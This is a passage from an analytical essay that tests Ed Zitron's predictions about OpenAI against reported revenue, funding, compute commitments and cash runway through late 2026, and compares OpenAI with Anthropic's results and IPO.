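Anthropic's results count against the idea that AI companies lose more as they grow. According to Dina, it had third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted operating margin of 15%. Zitron attributed an earlier profitable quarter to discounts that Elon Musk gave it on computing in May and June, but those months came before the third quarter.

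Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains that the two companies also count sales through cloud partners differently. If a partner sells $100 of model use and keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, while OpenAI records $80 of revenue. This makes Anthropic's sales look larger, but both methods give the same profit or loss in dollars.

### Annualised revenue

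Zitron considers annualised revenue worthless to anyone except the company and its investors. For example, in autumn 2026 the press reported that OpenAI's figure was $70 billion, when it was actually $50 billion. *Annualized Enron Rate* (Zitron, 2026) quotes Financial Times reporting that the higher figure came from investors who had added sales through cloud partners to make OpenAI comparable with Anthropic. But when the newspaper first asked, OpenAI had described the $70 billion as net revenue, which would include only the company's own cut.

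He also objects that money from customers who pay by use is not recurring, so a yearly figure multiplied up from one month is a poor guide to the next year. In *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, Peers similarly wrote that the measure was "not exactly what investors need to know" and wanted both companies to go public so they would have to disclose proper accounts.

Zitron's claim that OpenAI picks its best period is weaker. In an August article, he said the company multiplies its most recent four weeks of revenue by 12, but later in the article he called that period "hand-selected". The method is slightly conservative, since a year has 13 four-week periods. He also quoted a source who told The Information in March that annualized revenue would be $30 billion, instead of $25 billion, if OpenAI used only its latest week. Zitron took this as an admission that OpenAI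 exploits spikes in revenue, but the source was describing a calculation OpenAI had not used.

The quarterly results allow a rough check of OpenAI's $50 billion annualized revenue figure. If monthly revenue grew steadily and totaled $10 billion in the third quarter, it was about $2.9 billion in July, $3.3 billion in August and $3.8 billion in September. Multiplying September's revenue by 12 gives about $45 billion. OpenAI's figure is about 10% higher, so growth may have sped up late in the quarter, or those weeks may have been unusually good. But the figure held for two more months, which is hard to explain if September was a brief spike.

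Zitron also complained that run rates do not show whether revenue is falling. A company can choose when to publish one, but the same measure showed OpenAI's stalled growth in November. He has also used run rates himself. In 2025 Where's Your Ed At estimated OpenAI's July revenue at around $1 billion by dividing a $12 billion annualised figure by 12.

In August 2026 he wrote that OpenAI would have to reach $60 billion on this measure within three months to compete with Anthropic, and that missing the target would be the first sign of trouble. OpenAI fell about $10 billion short. He also thought price cuts were unlikely to speed up growth again, but revenue grew by almost 50% in the quarter when he was writing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents, which carry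 out tasks for users.

### Demand and technology since 2024

Zitron doubted that generative AI could bring OpenAI $10 billion a year. Two years later, the company took in that much in a single quarter. The dramatic slowdown he expected in 2025 did not happen.

OpenAI also gained users. About 350 million people used its services each month in 2024, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users, a total that may include products other than ChatGPT. Paying subscribers rose from about 10 million to 50 million by February 2026. Zitron had thought even half that increase was unattainable.

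Zitron had also treated weak sales to businesses as a sign that companies had little use for the technology. In November 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that most of the company's revenue now came from business customers (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

Zitron's remaining defense is that OpenAI sells its products too cheaply, so high sales do not prove that customers would pay a profitable price. The 2025 gross margin weakens this argument, but the 2026 price cuts may have lowered the margin since. Cheaper inference could offset the cuts, and The Information reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had found a way to halve its inference costs. The quarterly totals do not separate inference from research, so they don't show how the margin has changed.

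His technical forecast failed sooner. In July 2024 he wrote that generative AI was "peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". Two months later OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. It came out of Strawberry, a reasoning project he had given little chance. Later models used the same approach for harder problems and for the agents that OpenAI now sells to businesses. But the extra steps require more inference for each answer, and Zitron's doubt that Strawberry would rescue OpenAI's finances has held up so far.

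## Can OpenAI keep raising money and pay for what it has ordered?

In 2024 Zitron thought OpenAI's survival depended on Microsoft, which supplied its servers, had rights to its technology, could claim most of its future profits and paid much of its own investment in cloud credits. Two years later OpenAI had other large backers and suppliers. It had also ordered hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing, far more than it could pay for from current revenue.

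### Beyond Microsoft

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft exchanged its claim on profits for a stake of about 27% and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

The restructuring removed several obstacles to funding. The October 2024 investment could no longer turn into debt, and SoftBank no longer had grounds to withhold part of the money it had promised in 2025. OpenAI could now sell shares on the stock market, which Altman had ruled out under the old structure.

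In its funding announcement of March 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave as cloud suppliers. It also named Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Cerebras as chip suppliers, and was designing its own chip with Broadcom. OpenAI therefore depends less on Microsoft than it did, but some of the new suppliers are also its investors. It spends some of Amazon's and Nvidia's money on their own products, so Zitron's old comparison with an airline that invests in air miles now partly applies to them.

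### Promised and received

| Round | Promised, $ billions | Valuation, $ billions | Main backers | Received by early November 2026, $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 6.6 | 157 | Thrive Capital, Microsoft | 6.6 |
| March 2025 | 40 | 300 | SoftBank (30) | about 40.8 |
| March 2026 | 122 | 852 | Amazon (50), Nvidia (30), SoftBank (30) | at least 80 |
| October 2026 | 11, of up to 30 sought | 1,250 | SoftBank, MGX | 11 |

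The money often arrived long after the announcement. SoftBank and its partners paid only $10 billion of the 2025 round at first. Other investors added $8.3 billion in August, and SoftBank sent $22.5 billion on the last day of the year. Investors also bought $6.6 billion of existing shares that October, but that money went to the sellers, not OpenAI.

OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital". Amazon would pay $35 billion of its share only once OpenAI met certain conditions, rumored to be a stock market listing or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most work). Amazon paid around the end of July 2026, although OpenAI had not listed. In *What Happens If OpenAI Dies?* (August 2026), Zitron took this as a sign that OpenAI urgently needed cash. Neither company has published the conditions, so Amazon may have judged that OpenAI had met them.

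Amazon and SoftBank had paid their full $80 billion by 1 October, and most of the rest of the money has probably arrived too. OpenAI held about $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025 and more than $73 billion in cash and securities three months later, after burning $3.7 billion. If the two balances cover the same kinds of assets, investors paid in about $52 billion in that time. Amazon later paid $35 billion and SoftBank $30 billion, which brings the total to about $117 billion.

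Investors promised about $180 billion in the four rounds, and OpenAI had received at least $117 billion of it by the end of July 2026. Zitron had written in July 2024 that OpenAI would need more money than anyone had ever raised: $20 billion over two years to stay in business and another $20 billion to advance. He was right that it would have to keep raising money, but he greatly underestimated both how much it would need and how much investors would pay. His October 2024 forecast was more accurate in the short run. He expected OpenAI to need about $10 billion more by July 2025, which is what SoftBank and its partners first paid.

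Zitron has more recently argued that OpenAI is running out of investors. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank provided $110 billion of the $122 billion. The other $12 billion came from a long list of funds and included over $3 billion that individuals invested through banks. In August he wrote that SoftBank could not afford to invest any more, having borrowed $10 billion against its OpenAI shares, and that further rounds had become "near-impossible" without giant backers.

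The autumn funding round supports part of this. OpenAI had hoped to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of as much as $1.5 trillion. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported on 7 November that it had closed only the first $11 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Zitron's *Running Dry* cites a Wall Street Journal report that large investors had shown "tepid interest" and that OpenAI would now seek up to $20 billion more from wealthy families and individuals. But SoftBank did invest again. Zitron had also asked why anyone would buy in at around $865 billion, and the new investors bought in at a valuation 47% higher than March's.

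### What has OpenAI ordered?

Zitron's case now depends mainly on OpenAI's compute commitments, for which he uses several large figures:

- **$748 billion in order books.** In July 2026 Zitron, in *The OpenAI Bubble*, gave this as OpenAI's share of the "remaining performance obligations" of Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, meaning sales that they have under contract but have not yet delivered. He added at least $70 billion at smaller suppliers, a figure he credited to an analyst called Kakashii. These are contracts, but many run beyond 2030.
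- **More than $800 billion due by the end of 2030.** This is his own sum. Zitron based it on a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI projected $750 billion of compute spending through 2030, together with analysts' notes on its suppliers. He had worked through the industry's needs in a subscriber article, *How Much Money Does AI Need?*, using analysts' estimates and his own research. A projection shows what OpenAI plans to spend, which may be more than it is legally bound to spend.
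- **About $147 billion through 2027.** Notes from Wells Fargo, UBS and Barclays imply that OpenAI will provide over $126 billion of revenue to Microsoft, Amazon and Google in a year and a half. Zitron added about $20 billion for Oracle.
- **$100 billion to $200 billion to raise "basically every year" until 2030.** This is his judgment, and he does not derive it.

The $147 billion total is plausible, although Zitron calls it a commitment when most of it is a forecast of suppliers' sales. Wells Fargo expected Microsoft to receive $40.1 billion a year from OpenAI, and Microsoft did receive $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026. The Oracle figure may be too low. Wells Fargo expected Oracle to earn $10 billion from OpenAI in the year to May 2027 and $39 billion the following year, which comes to about $33 billion by the end of 2027 if each year's revenue is spread evenly. The total also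 leaves out CoreWeave, Cerebras, staff and data.

The best evidence on OpenAI's contracts is its own accounts, which showed about $665 billion of purchase commitments at the end of March 2026, mostly for compute (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). These commitments don't count as debt because OpenAI owes the money only when the supplier delivers. The company had no debt and spent just $46 million on its own equipment and buildings that quarter.

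Zitron also wrote in July that OpenAI "intends to burn" over $852 billion by the end of 2030. This figure is probably total spending, much of which revenue would cover. It can't be cash burn in the usual sense, because it would average about $190 billion a year, far above the $51 billion outflow that OpenAI projected for 2029.

According to Fortune (2025), the bank HSBC estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI's infrastructure would cost $792 billion by the end of 2030, which is close to Zitron's total. But HSBC put the funding gap, the amount OpenAI must raise, at $207 billion, because it expected OpenAI's customers to pay for most of the rest.

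### The $400 billion forecast

Zitron had made a similar argument a year earlier about a much shorter period. In September 2025, after Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, he argued in *OpenAI Needs A Trillion Dollars In The Next Four Years* that there was not enough money to build what OpenAI had promised. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, agreed but said there was enough to continue for "a little while longer".

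OpenAI then planned data centers that would draw 17 gigawatts of power, and new agreements with AMD and Broadcom soon raised the total to 33. In October, Zitron published *OpenAI Needs $400 Billion In The Next 12 Months* in Where's Your Ed At. He noted that the first gigawatts of AMD and Nvidia chips were due in the second half of 2026, and conservatively estimated that the data centers for them would cost over $100 billion. According to daily.dev's summary of the essay, he assumed that each gigawatt would cost $50 billion and take two and a half years.

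The price of $50 billion per gigawatt was reasonable. Nenni reports in *OpenAI would have to spend over $1 trillion* that analysts at Citi used the same figure, which puts the 26 gigawatts in the three chip agreements at $1.3 trillion. But OpenAI did not raise $400 billion in the next 12 months. It received less than $150 billion, including new promises, and stayed in business.

Zitron's point about construction helps to explain why. If a site takes two and a half years to build, OpenAI can't use it within one year, and most of the bills also come later. By August 2026, after two years of work, builders had finished three of the eight buildings at Abilene, Texas, OpenAI's most advanced large site. Nvidia's $100 billion was in a letter of intent, and the company eventually invested $30 billion. Zitron was right to doubt the timetable, but he wrongly treated the announcements as bills that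 OpenAI had to pay on time.

### How long would the money last?

OpenAI's latest reported balance was $73 billion on 31 March 2026. Adding later investments and subtracting adjusted operating losses, as if they were cash losses, gives a rough estimate for the autumn.

| | $ billions |
|---|---|
| Cash and securities, 31 March 2026 | 73 |
| From SoftBank, April and July | +20 |
| From Amazon, about 31 July | +35 |
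| Adjusted operating losses, April to September | −21 |
| Share buyback, August | −7 |
| Estimated balance, 30 September | 100 |
| From SoftBank on 1 October, and the autumn round | +21 |
| Available from October | 121 |

Zitron described a $7 billion "internal share buyback", but it is unclear who bought the shares. If OpenAI did, it spent that cash, but if outside investors did, as in October 2025, its cash balance did not change. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) points out that operating losses are a poor measure of cash use. OpenAI's adjusted loss in the first quarter was nearly twice its cash burn. Advance payments to suppliers could instead raise cash burn relative to losses.

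At a steady loss of $11 billion a quarter, $121 billion would last 11 quarters, until the middle of 2029. The buyback changes that date by only about two months.

Zitron expects the losses to grow as new data centers open. His $147 billion, spread over the six quarters to the end of 2027, is $24.5 billion a quarter. If staff, marketing and other costs add $5 billion a quarter, and revenue stays at $12.5 billion, the quarterly rate OpenAI reported for the end of September, OpenAI would use up $17 billion a quarter. It would have about $36 billion left at the end of 2027 and run out around the middle of 2028. Even with no growth, it could probably get through 2027 on the money it already has, though it would want to raise more well before the end. Zitron thought it would almost certainly need a round on the scale of the $122 billion one by March 2027.

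The bills after 2027 are much harder to meet. Subtracting $147 billion from Zitron's $800 billion leaves a compute bill of $653 billion for 2028 to 2030. The projections he cites have OpenAI's revenue reaching $284 billion in 2030, and their growth rates imply about $103 billion in 2028 and $173 billion in 2029. The three years' revenue would total $560 billion, leaving $93 billion of the compute bill unpaid before any other costs. If OpenAI earned half as much as projected, the gap would be $373 billion, or about $124 billion a year. Zitron's range of $100 billion to $200 billion a year is therefore reasonable for those years if growth falls well short of the projections and OpenAI still pays for everything it has ordered.

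### Can the orders shrink?

OpenAI has already abandoned some plans. In 2025 it announced that it would buy 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month, about 40% of world supply, but the agreement was only a memorandum of understanding and OpenAI never bought the wafers. Altman had spoken of $1.4 trillion of compute over eight years, but in February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. The plan seems to have grown again since then, as the later Wall Street Journal projection is $750 billion.

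Signed contracts are harder to get out of, but other companies bear some of the risk. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease on a planned data center in Ohio. If OpenAI abandons the lease and the developer, SB Energy, can't find another tenant, SB Energy would try to sell the site, and Nvidia would cover up to $105 billion of any shortfall in its value. The guarantee applies only to finished buildings and does not cover OpenAI's rent. Broadcom and Microsoft may also finance the custom chips that OpenAI plans to use, which would cost $87.5 billion over three years by Wells Fargo's estimates. Zitron left the chips out of his total because he could not tell how much OpenAI would owe for them.

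OpenAI can also delay payment. According to Zitron, its terms with CoreWeave allow it to pay 360 days after receiving a bill. He expects Microsoft, Amazon and Google to accept late payment or shares rather than let such a large customer fail, and HSBC's analysts also thought the bigger suppliers would be flexible. Oracle and CoreWeave are less able to be flexible because they borrowed heavily to build data centers. Zitron expects Oracle to sue if OpenAI breaks its contract.

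OpenAI could therefore survive by paying its suppliers much less than they expect. That might be nearly as bad for Oracle's lenders as OpenAI's collapse, so Zitron's warning about the suppliers can be right even if his forecast for OpenAI is wrong. He also uses "death" broadly. His scenarios, which he calls speculation, include a takeover by Microsoft, which would keep the models and many of the customers but cancel the contracts with other cloud companies.

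### The case for spending first

OpenAI argues that more compute produces better models, which attract more customers, whose payments fund more compute. Newer chips and software also reduce the cost of each answer. The company points out that its revenue and computing capacity have grown rapidly together since ChatGPT's release. Because data centers take years to build, a company that waits for the revenue before ordering will have to turn customers away.

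Reuters reported in August, in an article Zitron criticized, that Wall Street was valuing Anthropic on its expected revenue two years later, on the theory that training and staff costs would take a smaller share of revenue as sales grew. OpenAI's results for 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 did move in that direction.

But revenue and compute would also rise together if each new sale required more computing, as Zitron claims. The argument for ordering early depends on demand arriving when the data centers open. If OpenAI's sales stop growing before then, the orders meant to support its growth will become its biggest problem.

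### The stock market listing

A stock market listing would give OpenAI access to far more investors. The company filed confidentially for one on 8 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). Later that month the New York Times reported that OpenAI's advisers had told executives they could wait until 2027 for a $1 trillion valuation or list sooner at a lower one. Altman refused to go below $1 trillion. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO* that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told staff in August that the target was 2027, or earlier if growth stayed strong.

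That month Zitron wrote that if Anthropic listed first, he could not see "a viable (or reasonable) path" for OpenAI to follow. He expected Anthropic's published accounts to put investors off both companies.

Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17% higher, at just over $97, on a day when American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows. CBS News valued the company at more than $2 trillion at the day's peak of $114.99 a share, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) valued it at $1.3 trillion at the close. The fall in the share price explains only part of that difference, so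 the two reports probably counted different numbers of shares.

Investors who had read Anthropic's accounts were willing to supply almost as much in a single sale as Zitron says OpenAI needs in a year. That weakens his reason for thinking OpenAI can't follow. But Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit in the third quarter, whereas OpenAI's adjusted loss was larger than its revenue. Investors who put their money into Anthropic may also have less to spend on a rival. OpenAI still plans to list in 2027.
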